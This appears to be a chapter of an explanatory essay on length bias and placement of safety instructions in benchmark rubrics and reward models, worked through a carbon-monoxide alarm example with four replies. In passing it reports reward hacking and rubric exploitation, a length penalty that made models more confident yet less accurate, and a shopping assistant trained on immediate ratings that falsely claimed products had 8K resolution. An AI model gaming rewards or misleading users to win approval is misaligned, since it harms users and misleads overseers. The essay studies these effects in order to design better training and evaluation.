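A linear length penalty may subtract too many points from very long answers. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,300 characters more than GPT-5 on HealthBench and scored only 1.1 points higher, although the rate implies a gain of nearly 8. Either GPT-5.1's answers were worse in other ways, or extra text stops adding points once an answer has met most of the criteria it can. The average scores and lengths don't distinguish between these explanations.

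Other organisations have started to use the rule. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models by an open collaboration of the same name, uses length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases with rubrics developed by physicians. The comparison includes Gemini and Claude models, but OpenAI computed the rate from its own models. If another company's models gain more or fewer points from each extra paragraph than OpenAI's do, the same rate will undercorrect or overcorrect their scores.

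*InclusionMed* leaves out the original HealthBench because it barely separated the eight models tested on it. OpenAI also considers that benchmark close to its noise ceiling for the best models and recommends the Professional version instead.

### The four replies after the adjustment

Under the alarm rubric, A and D scored 42.9 for presence, and B and C scored 100. A and D are 1,600 characters under the neutral length, and B and C are 1,000 over it. The next table applies each of OpenAI's rates to those scores.

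| Rate taken from | Points per 500 characters | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 42.9 | 100 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 43.5 | 99.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 47.6 | 97.1 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 55.4 | 92.2 |

The length penalty narrows the gap, but both ties remain. B scores the same as C at every penalty rate, although B buries the instruction to leave. D gets the same 9.6-point bonus as A at the HealthBench rate, although D omits the instruction.

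No correction that depends only on the question and the length of the answer can break these ties. If *r* is a reply's score and *f*(*L*) is whatever the correction subtracts at length *L*, then for B and C, which have the same length,

(*r*(B) − *f*(*L*)) − (*r*(C) − *f*(*L*)) = *r*(B) − *r*(C)

The correction cancels out no matter how curved or steep *f* is. The same holds for A and D.

The adjustment doesn't cancel B's gain from its battery advice either. At the HealthBench rate, B's extra 2,600 characters lower its score by 15.5 points relative to A's, but meeting the four criteria on batteries and installation adds 57.1. A would overtake B only at a rate of about 11 points per 500 characters. At that rate, a reply of a few words that met no criteria would score nearly 44 points, more than A scored before the adjustment.

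The adjustment works better when the rubric gives the critical instruction far more weight. If that criterion were worth 100 points instead of 10, A would score 84 and D 12 before the adjustment. Adjusted at the HealthBench rate, A would score 93.6, just below the 94.0 for B and C, and D would score 21.6. A would lead if the weight exceeded about 104. A heavy safety weight and a moderate length adjustment can therefore rank A above B together, though neither would do so alone. They would also rank A above C, which is harder to justify, and B and C would still tie.

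### Removing length from a reward model

Adjusting a benchmark changes the scores a developer reports, but the developer has to change the reward to affect what the assistant learns. The main methods differ in where they make that change.

The most direct correction is to *subtract a fitted length term*. A developer scores a large set of answers, estimates how the reward rises with length and subtracts that estimated contribution from every score. In the earlier worked example, the reward model added 0.2 for each extra 100 words and 0.5 for prominence. Subtracting exactly 0.2 per 100 words would remove B's length advantage, and the predicted chance that people prefer A would rise from 0.41 to 0.62.

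But the fit captures everything that correlates with length. If half of the 0.2 came from useful information that longer answers tend to contain, the correction would remove that credit too. It would also leave C's lead over B unchanged, because the two replies have the same length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested two published corrections for length bias with five reward models. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and selected the one with the highest reward. One correction fits a smooth curve to reward and length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

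The same correction was much less effective within individual prompts. The four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original. On school maths questions, all five favoured longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before. Training compares an assistant's answer with other answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure can improve while the training signal gets worse. The selected answers to the general instructions got better in two cases and worse in two others, and accuracy on the maths questions fell by 3.6 points in one case.

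*Counterfactual training pairs*, such as those that Kim and colleagues construct, change the data instead of the finished score. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take a related approach, using an augmented dataset to train the reward model to separate preferences about an answer's meaning from preferences about its length. They also aim to make models better at following explicit length requests, which fine-tuned models consistently struggled to do in their early tests.

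This approach doesn't need a formula for how reward rises with length, but the developer has to decide which differences between replies shouldn't matter. If the developer labels reply A and its padded version equally good, the reward model learns neither to favour padding nor to penalise it, even when the padding comes before the instruction to leave.

Another method *adjusts for the type of query*. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that people want long answers to some questions and short answers to others, so removing the influence of length everywhere makes a reward model less accurate. They expect people to like detail when the request is to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but think a direct answer is enough when the question is what makes garlic spicy.

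Their reward model produces a quality score and a length score for each answer, along with a weight based on the prompt alone:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Training moves the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and raises the length score's. Bu and colleagues compared this model with an uncorrected one and with two other corrections, Bal and Odin. Bal balances the training data, while Odin learns length in a separate part of the reward model, which can then be left out. The main experiments used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers that Singhal and colleagues had also studied.

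| | Uncorrected | Bal | Odin | Adjusted by query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors on length-neutral pairs | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Errors on length-sensitive pairs | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Average answer length after training | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
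| Won / lost against the uncorrected model's answers | – | 25% / 45% | 28% / 31% | 37% / 28% |

Bal and Odin nearly removed the correlation with length, but they matched human judgements less often than the uncorrected model did. They made far fewer errors on the length-neutral pairs and more than twice as many on the length-sensitive ones. The adjustment by query avoided most of that loss. It raised overall agreement by only one percentage point, but the answers produced after training with it won more comparisons than they lost and were about 13 per cent shorter.

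Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without independently judging what each question needed, so the split between the two kinds of pair is less informative than it sounds. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and its own length bias may have affected the results, though it still chose the adjusted model's answers over the longer ones from the uncorrected model. The researchers also found in preliminary experiments that training doesn't lengthen answers with every model and dataset, so the benefit may not carry over to others.

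If the weight on length depended on the prompt, a reward model could learn to favour short answers for people in danger. For the alarm question, it would first have to detect the danger in a message that asks about a battery. It would then apply the same weight to all four replies, which could raise A relative to B but would help D as much as A.

### When another bias replaces length

Even after length is removed from a reward, training still favours whatever else raises it. Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction aimed at one bias pushes the assistant towards another. The features that raise a reward without improving an answer often occur together, so when one no longer raises the reward, training may rely more on the others.

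They demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and a reward model from the Skywork family. In some runs the reward was the reward model's score alone, and in others it was that score minus 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens of the answer. They trained four copies at each setting for 600 steps, then tested the copies on factual questions and asked them to state their confidence in their answers.

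| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence carried no information. The penalty shortened answers by about a sixth, as intended. But the models also became more confident while giving fewer right answers to open questions, and their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

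Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

A partial explanation is that hedges such as "this may be" take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. It is less clear why the models also got more open questions wrong. The researchers used one small model, one reward model and fixed penalties chosen in advance, so a larger model or a milder penalty might have done better.

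A length penalty might also favour agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. But length and agreement had no reliable connection when the researchers asked for a plain verdict, and in the training experiment the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users. Even so, telling someone they are mistaken often takes an extra sentence. Reply A uses 119 characters to explain that the noise and the headache can mean gas, an explanation D leaves out because it accepts the user's theory.

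Developers can easily miss a substitution because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. After training, the assistant writes different answers, and the reward may behave differently on those. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish several outcomes:

- In a successful correction, answers improve and no other unwanted feature changes.
- In a contaminated success, answers improve overall, but another bias also shifts.
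- In a substitution, another bias shifts and answers get no better, or get worse.
- In an overcorrection, answers get worse without any such shift, for example because the penalty removed useful detail.

No score computed only from the fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof uses four cases that differ only in the model that training starts from. All four give identical test results, but each leads to a different outcome. Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from models trained with and without the correction, if they measure both quality and the other features that might have shifted.

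Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to confirm that its correction succeeded. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting, though in two of these the decline appeared only when Lamparth's team retested the methods. Another 12 reported that answers improved after training, but not how other features changed, so a substitution can't be ruled out. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the trained model's answers. Many of these corrections may have worked, but most of the works lack the evidence needed to tell. None of the 30 measured changes in the trained model's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to affect.

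The recommended remedy takes fairly little work. A developer would run a short training session with the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose among sampled answers, and then report accuracy together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The developer should repeat this with at least two different starting models. Even then, the test covers only the features on the list.

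### Could a penalty remove the critical instruction?

Lamparth and colleagues did not track safety instructions, so the idea that a length penalty could trim one is an inference from how such penalties work. Each character lowers the reward by the same amount, so training encourages cutting the text that adds the least reward for its length. That text could be a safety instruction, even when the reader needs other parts of the answer less.

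In the editing experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, clinical answers lost 0.9 points without their key recommendation. At OpenAI's HealthBench rate, that is roughly the length penalty for 150 characters. If a developer used the adjusted score as a training reward, dropping any recommendation longer than that would raise the reward. Training would keep the first two sentences of A, which take up just under 100 characters. It might not keep all of A, because the full text, with the reason to leave and the warning not to go back in, incurs a penalty of about 2.4 points.

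By contrast, naming an extra medical item gains 7.3 points, enough to offset the penalty on some 1,200 characters. The penalty would therefore leave much of the padding in place, while including the key recommendation would lower the score. The exact figures mean little because the penalty rate and the edits come from different rubrics. A rubric that gave the critical instruction a heavy weight would protect it. In the alarm rubric, deleting the two sentences would reduce the penalty by 0.6 points but lose 42.9 points.

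A reward model offers no such guarantee, because nobody has listed what it must reward. A length penalty may be especially likely to remove hedged warnings. The user's alarm may only have a flat battery, so an honest answer has to say that the noise *can* mean gas and that they should leave in case it does. If a penalty teaches the assistant to drop uncertain possibilities and commit to one explanation, the assistant may choose the battery, which the user has already suggested, and give an answer like D.

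However, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on physicians' criteria rose slightly under a lower length limit, which suggests that the cuts mostly removed text that hadn't been helping. A penalty could also turn B into A by removing the battery advice, if the reward model highly rewarded telling the user to leave.

Average scores can't show whether shorter answers have lost optional detail or urgent advice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave shorter answers than GPT-5.5 and scored 2.8 points lower on HealthBench. OpenAI doesn't break down the loss by criterion, so it could have come from either or both. To find out what a penalty removes, a developer could add the critical instruction to the features that Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking. The developer would train with and without the penalty, test each version on questions that conceal a danger, and count how many answers contain the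 instruction and how many characters come before it.

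## Scoring rules that credit prominence

Length adjustments can't distinguish reply B from reply C, because they depend only on how long a reply is. To prefer C, a score has to consider where the instruction appears. Health communicators and search researchers have scored placement for more than a decade, though mostly to check finished texts rather than to train models.

### Instruments that already score placement

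The CDC's Clear Communication Index (2014) is a checklist of up to 20 yes-or-no questions for public-health material. Before scoring, the reviewer writes down the main message, "the one thing the audience must remember". The material gets a point if this message is in the first paragraph or section, and another if font, colour, headings or other visual cues emphasise it. It gets another point if the first section summarises the most important information, including the main message. On a web page, readers must be able to see that section without scrolling.

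Naming the message beforehand avoids the problem with splitting a compound criterion. If reply B began with "Open the battery case", it would get no credit for its opening, because the reviewer has already recorded "leave the house" as the message.

The index's weakness is how it combines the answers. The reviewer divides the total points by the number of questions that apply, and a score of 90 per cent or more counts as excellent. If all 20 questions apply, a leaflet can fail both placement questions, pass everything else and still score 90 per cent.

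The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, is similar. It has 24 items for printed material and gives separate percentages for how easily a patient could understand the material and act on it, so a high score for explanation can't offset a low one for action. Material earns credit for using visual cues to mark key points and for clearly identifying at least one action, but no item covers where that action appears. Another item requires that nothing in the material distract from its purpose. A reviewer who took the purpose of reply B to be changing a battery could count the instruction to leave as a distraction.

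Search researchers have a formula for placement. Sakai, Kato and Song (2011), in *Overview of NTCIR-9 1CLICK*, describe a contest in which search systems had to answer each query with one short text instead of a list of links. Assessors marked the useful facts in each text, and the *S-measure* gave a fact less credit the later it came:

S = sum of *w* × max(0, *L* − position in the text) / sum of *w* × max(0, *L* − position in the ideal text)

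Here *w* is the importance of a fact, and *L* is the point at which the reader stops reading. The top sum covers the facts in the text, and the bottom sum covers all the facts it could have contained, in the best order. A fact's position is where it ends, because the reader has to read all of it. The contest set *L* at 500 Japanese characters, about one minute of reading. One text about Kobe's central library had the relevant facts at the very end, so the S-measure and a measure that ignored position gave different results for it.

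The choice of *L* can change which text scores higher. Sakai and Kato's *One Click One Revisited* (2012) rescored the contest with different values. For one query about a resort, one system found four facts and another found three but put them nearer the start. Their respective scores were 0.200 and 0.332 with a one-minute reader, and 0.120 and 0.528 with a 30-second reader. Across all 60 queries, doubling *L* to two minutes hardly changed the ranking of the systems, while halving it to 30 seconds changed it considerably. Sakai and Kato recommend reporting results for more than one value of *L*.

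Scoring by hand is slow. Assessors took an average of 151 seconds per text, but they were checking for about 47 possible facts per query. An alarm question has only one or two critical instructions, so scoring each answer should take much less time.

Zhou and colleagues brought placement into training with a self-refinement prompt that calls for urgent guidance "in the first lines". The prompt shapes the answers that the model learns from rather than scoring them. When the researchers left out the whole safety review, the trained model's HealthBench score fell only from 63.8 to 63.4, and its score on the hard questions from 43.1 to 43.0. These small drops don't show that the prompt failed to move urgent advice forward, because most HealthBench criteria check whether advice is present and would hardly register a change in its position. The model's communication score also fell, and Zhou and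 colleagues think this may be because its answers had become more complete and less concise.

### A discount for late instructions

The following rule is an invented illustration, and nobody has tested it. It gives the critical instruction a credit *v*, which falls in a straight line with the amount of text in front:

*v* = max(0, 1 − characters before the instruction / 600)

If the instruction is absent, *v* is 0. The formula has the same shape as the S-measure, except that it counts characters only up to the start of the instruction. Six hundred characters are about 100 English words, or 25 seconds of reading, so the assumed reader is slightly less patient than Sakai and Kato's, who reads for 30 seconds. Replies A and C get a *v* of 1. B has 2,100 characters before the instruction and gets 0, as does D.

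A developer could apply *v* to the critical criterion alone or to the whole score. The results below are for the alarm rubric, in which the critical criterion is worth 10 of the 35 points.

| Reply | *v* | Original score | Critical criterion × *v* | Whole score × *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 71.4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0 |

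Discounting the critical criterion breaks the tie between B and C, but B still scores nearly 29 points higher than A. B loses 10 points for the buried instruction but keeps 20 points for battery and installation advice that A lacks.

This would have a perverse effect in training, where each answer's reward is measured against its group's average. The four discounted scores average 64.3, so B would count as better than average and A as worse. The assistant would learn to write like C, but also more like B and less like A.

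Giving the critical criterion more weight would help. A outscores B once that criterion is worth more than 20 points, and at 100 points the scores are 100 for C, 84 for A, 20 for B and 12 for D. But the necessary weight depends on the other criteria in the rubric. If the writer added ten more 5-point criteria on alarm maintenance and B met them all, the critical criterion would need to be worth more than 70 points for A to win.

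Multiplying the whole score by *v* keeps B's score at 0, however many criteria on batteries it meets. The group average is now 35.7, with C and A above it and B and D below.

This version scores both B and D at 0, although B would save any reader who reached the instruction and D wouldn't. If a group contained only replies like these two, every reward would be the same and the assistant would learn nothing from the group. The simplest fix is to give any instruction that is present a credit of at least 0.1, wherever it appears. B would then score 10 and D would still score 0.

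Good marks elsewhere can also make up for moderately bad placement. If B gave the instruction after 300 characters, it would score 50 and beat A. It would fall behind A only if more than about 343 characters came before the instruction.

Nor does *v* take any notice of what follows the instruction, so it can't rank A above C. The S-measure has the same blind spot. To correct it, Sakai and Kato add a measure of terseness, *T*, which is the share of the text taken up by the useful facts in their shortest form. They combine the two measures as

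combined score = (1 + *β*²) × *T* × *S* / (*β*² × *T* + *S*)

where a larger *β* gives more weight to placement and less to terseness. They tried values up to 20. Suppose that the two sentences telling the user to leave and call, 96 characters in all, are the only useful text. *T* is then 0.24 for A and 0.032 for C. If *S* is 1 for both and *β* is 10, A scores 0.97 and C scores 0.77.

The earlier evidence supports that ranking, but the formula produces it for a poor reason. It counts A's explanation of the danger as waste, just like C's advice on servicing the furnace. Cutting the explanation would raise A's score to 1. Anyone who used *T* would first have to list the supporting sentences that count as useful.

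### Rules that good marks elsewhere can't offset

Under a *non-compensatory rule*, good marks elsewhere cannot make up for failing one criterion. Multiplying by *v* is non-compensatory when *v* is 0. Several recent evaluation schemes have such rules, though for other faults.

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) rate medical answers from 1 to 5 in seven areas and add a separate safety flag. An answer gets the flag if it recommends something the patient must not have, leaves out an essential safety action, or recommends seeking help too late. A high average cannot cancel the flag. Case writers must write down the hazard, the time limit and the acceptable actions for each case before they look at any answers.

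Reply B would probably not be flagged, because it includes the essential action and the rule covers delays that the answer recommends, not delays caused by reading it. Placement does affect the ordinary ratings. An answer in which "key information is buried" gets 1 for clarity, and only an answer whose call for help is prominent and unambiguous gets 5 for recognising an emergency. But if B got 1 for clarity, 4 for recognising the emergency and 5 for everything else, its overall average would still be about 4.8. Jiang and colleagues make that average optional and prefer to report the separate ratings, which would show the 1. They have not yet tested whether different raters would agree.

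*HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) uses a stricter scheme for a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone. Judges score each answer from 0 to 5, but any of twelve *safety overrides* limits the score to 0 or 1, "even if the rest of the answer is good". The overrides include giving water to an unconscious person, removing a tourniquet, leaving out rescue breaths for someone who has drowned, and advising someone to wait and see after a box jellyfish sting.

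All twelve concern wrong or missing advice, not placement. That omission is reasonable for this assistant because its answers are too short to bury much. They averaged 43 words after training on short first-aid answers, compared with 134 for the untrained model. The omission would be harder to justify for a general assistant that writes 500 words about an alarm.

The same idea has also worked as a training reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer's reward is 0 if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise it gets the usual weighted sum. On tasks that combine images and text, their method beat training on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method has several other new parts, so this comparison doesn't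 show how much the essential criteria contributed.

Under the alarm rubric, such a gate would give D 0 and leave B at 100, because B contains the instruction. But a developer could use *v* as the score for the essential criterion. Yu and colleagues count anything below 0.5 as a failure, so an instruction that came after more than 300 characters would reduce the reward to 0. Up to that point, the gate lowers the reward less than multiplication does. A version of B with the instruction after 240 characters would get 88.6 points with the gate and only 60 with multiplication. The drawback is that moving a single word across the 300-character threshold could reduce the reward to 0.

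### What could go wrong in training

Yu and colleagues point out that any consistent scoring mistake becomes an incentive in training, unlike in an evaluation. A model can exploit a prominence reward in several ways.

The easiest way to exploit such a rule is to open every reply with a warning. If developers apply the rule only to dangerous prompts, the assistant loses no points for urgent first lines elsewhere, and people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Training therefore needs harmless prompts that closely resemble the dangerous ones. For the alarm question, the harmless version might come from a user whose alarm chirps once a minute and shows "low battery", and whose household all feel well. The right reply explains how to change the battery, and a reply that began "Go outside now" would lose points.

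The size of that loss determines how cautious the assistant becomes. Suppose that a correct urgent opening gains *g* points when there is danger and an unnecessary one loses *h* points when there isn't. An assistant that isn't sure does best by opening with the warning whenever the chance of danger is greater than

*h* / (*g* + *h*)

If *g* is 100 and *h* is 25, the warning raises the expected score when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. If *h* is 5, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent. For a gas that can kill, the lower threshold is easier to defend, although it produces more unnecessary warnings. A developer who sets *h* by trial and error is also choosing a threshold, but without stating it.

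A careless judge could also accept a vague first line, such as "a beeping alarm can be serious". Judges often accept an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion, so it is risky to have them check the instruction and its position in a single criterion.

For criteria with a checkable answer, Yu and colleagues have a language model copy the relevant value out of the reply and ordinary code compare it with the target. They don't show the model the target, because it might report that instead of what the reply contains. In the alarm example, a model would copy out the first sentence that tells the user to leave the house. Code would confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the reply and count the characters before it. The count should use the text as the reader sees it, without the marks that produce bold or headings.

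Code can determine only where an instruction appears. Deciding whether "you may want to step outside" is an instruction to leave takes judgement, so the written key for each prompt needs examples of wordings that do and don't count. The rule also needs a separate check for contradictions, because "Go outside now, but first see whether a new battery stops the noise" would get full credit for placement.

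Developers can test the judge before training begins. Salvi and colleagues mixed 45 answers with known faults or merits into the real ones. These controls included reference answers, answers that only said to call the emergency services, fluent but unhelpful answers, and six with one dangerous instruction. All four judge models scored every control within the expected range and caught all six dangerous instructions. On real answers, two judges gave exactly the same score only 53 to 64 per cent of the time, so obvious controls may be too easy. A test for prominence would include B, C, a reply with a vague opening and one that contradicts itself.

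Wrong labels are harder to deal with. Somebody has to decide which prompts are dangerous, and the alarm question looks like a request about a battery. Salvi and colleagues had a small language model label 5,550 first-aid questions and answers as either a life-threatening emergency or a non-urgent question, and it marked 22.2 per cent as safety-critical. The label didn't decide an answer's whole score in their study, but it would under a multiplicative rule. B would go back to scoring 100 if the label missed the danger, and a good reply about batteries would score 0 if the label found danger where there was none.

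The second kind of error could easily be more common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and a labeller classifies 95 per cent of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly. It would mark 19 dangerous prompts and 49 harmless ones as dangerous, so 72 per cent of its marks would be wrong. People could review all 68 in a day or so and write the kind of key that Jiang and colleagues describe for the 19 dangerous ones. Finding the one dangerous prompt that the labeller missed would take far longer, but reviewers could estimate the number of missed prompts from a sample of the unmarked ones. For prompts on which reviewers disagree, the developer could discount only the critical criterion, since a mistake would then do much less harm.

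Some prompts call for several critical instructions, and only one can come first. Averaging their credits would let a well-placed instruction make up for a missing one. Using the lowest credit avoids that, but the second instruction then lowers the score because it has to follow the first. The S-measure deals with this by comparing the text with the best possible arrangement.

When two facts are equally important, the S-measure's ideal text puts the shorter one first. "Call the emergency services from outside" is shorter than "Go outside now and take everyone in the home with you", so the ideal reply would begin with the call. With *L* at 600, reply A would lose about 1 per cent for correctly putting the instruction to leave first. A higher weight for that instruction corrects this.

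In the shower answer, the instruction to rinse off the limescale remover belongs at step six, where *v* would be 0. The scoring rule should instead measure its position from that step and give credit if it comes within the step and before the words "apply the bleach". The short warning at the top would earn separate credit, measured from the start of the reply. Each key would therefore have to record where to measure position from.

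A model can also overfit to a fixed limit of 600 characters. Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to a single estimate of what makes an answer good, and their general formula averages the reward over several possible rubrics. Averaging over several values of *L*, as Sakai and Kato's results would also suggest, would keep the assistant from treating one exact character position as the point where readers stop reading.

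### Testing the rule on readers

None of these repairs shows that readers do better when *v* is higher. Testing that requires an experiment that varies placement and length separately. Every version in the table contains all four of A's safety sentences. Any remaining text is battery advice, placed before those sentences, after them or both.

| Version | Characters before the safety advice | Characters after it | *v* |
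|---|---|---|---|
| Short, advice first | 0 | 400 | 1 |
| Short, advice last | 400 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Long, advice first | 0 | 2,600 | 1 |
| Long, advice early | 400 | 2,200 | 0.33 |
| Long, advice last | 2,600 | 0 | 0 |

The three long versions are equally long, so any difference in how well readers do with them comes from placement. The two versions with the instruction first differ only in how much text follows it, and so do the two with 400 characters before it. If readers did equally well with both versions in each pair, text after the instruction would be harmless and leaving it out of *v* would be correct.

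Participants would read one version on their own phone and imagine that the alarm was sounding. They would press a button as soon as they knew what they would do first, then type their answer, because a list of options that included "go outside" would give the answer away. Raters who didn't know which version each participant had read would sort the replies. The main results would be the share who chose to leave the house and the time they took to decide. The participants have to be people, because simulated patients did not behave like real ones in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

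The researchers would need about 290 people for each version, or 1,450 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent in the share who leave. That is close to the 1,298 people in Bean and colleagues' study. One alarm question wouldn't be enough, so the trial should cover a range of dangers, with different people reading about each. It should also include the harmless matches described above, to measure how many people go outside unnecessarily because of a prominent warning.

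The results could show that the invented rule is much too harsh. Suppose 80 per cent of readers chose to leave when the advice came first, 72 per cent when it came after 400 characters and 50 per cent when it came after 2,600. Dividing each figure by 80 shows that the credits should be 1, 0.9 and about 0.63, instead of 1, 0.33 and 0. Reply B's credit would then be roughly 0.69, which would reduce its original 100 points to 69, and B would again score higher than A.

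That would mean the rubric gives too much weight to battery advice for someone who may be breathing carbon monoxide, not that B is the better reply. A steep discount hides this fault by wrongly treating a buried instruction as worthless. A developer who measured how readers behave would also have to correct the weights and decide how much battery advice should count compared with a greater chance that the user leaves.

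### Rewarding what happens afterwards

A more ambitious approach rewards the result of an answer directly. Ordinary preference training relies on what raters think right after reading the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve people's well-being, explains that these judgements are easy to collect and train on, while later outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

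Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid this problem by simulating the outcome. Someone who rates an answer immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and the answer itself can make that prediction too hopeful. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then works out whether the product has what the customer needed. The evaluator, also a language model, compares two such conversations only after this step. The researchers trained one assistant this way and another on immediate judgements.

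They then tested both assistants on 200 people, who each had a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. *Utility* was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price of the one they chose.

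| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two assistants about equally at first, but those who used the one trained on immediate judgements ended up worse off, on average, than someone who bought nothing. In one example, that assistant falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly reported that none did.

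In the alarm example, an evaluator who had only read B might like its thorough battery advice. An evaluator who knew before rating B that the user had stayed indoors to follow that advice would rate it very differently. Rating answers after learning what the user did could reward prominence without a formula for position, since badly placed instructions would lead to worse outcomes.

Shopping is an easier case to simulate, though, because the first assistant's customers were harmed by false information. A simulated customer who believes a false claim will buy the wrong television, just as a person would. B contains nothing false, and it fails only if the reader stops before the instruction or doesn't recognise it. A language model that processes all 3,000 characters will probably do neither. The simulated reader would then leave the house as readily after reading B as after reading C, and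 the two answers would earn the same reward.

Mistakes in simulating how people read can do harm, because the assistant decides how much text to put before the instruction. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation do little harm because the assistant can't influence them through what it tells the user, but that reasoning applies to facts such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. If simulated readers never lose patience, the assistant can bury the instruction without losing credit. Developers would have to fit the simulated reader to data from a trial like the one above, so that it misses late instructions about as often as people do.
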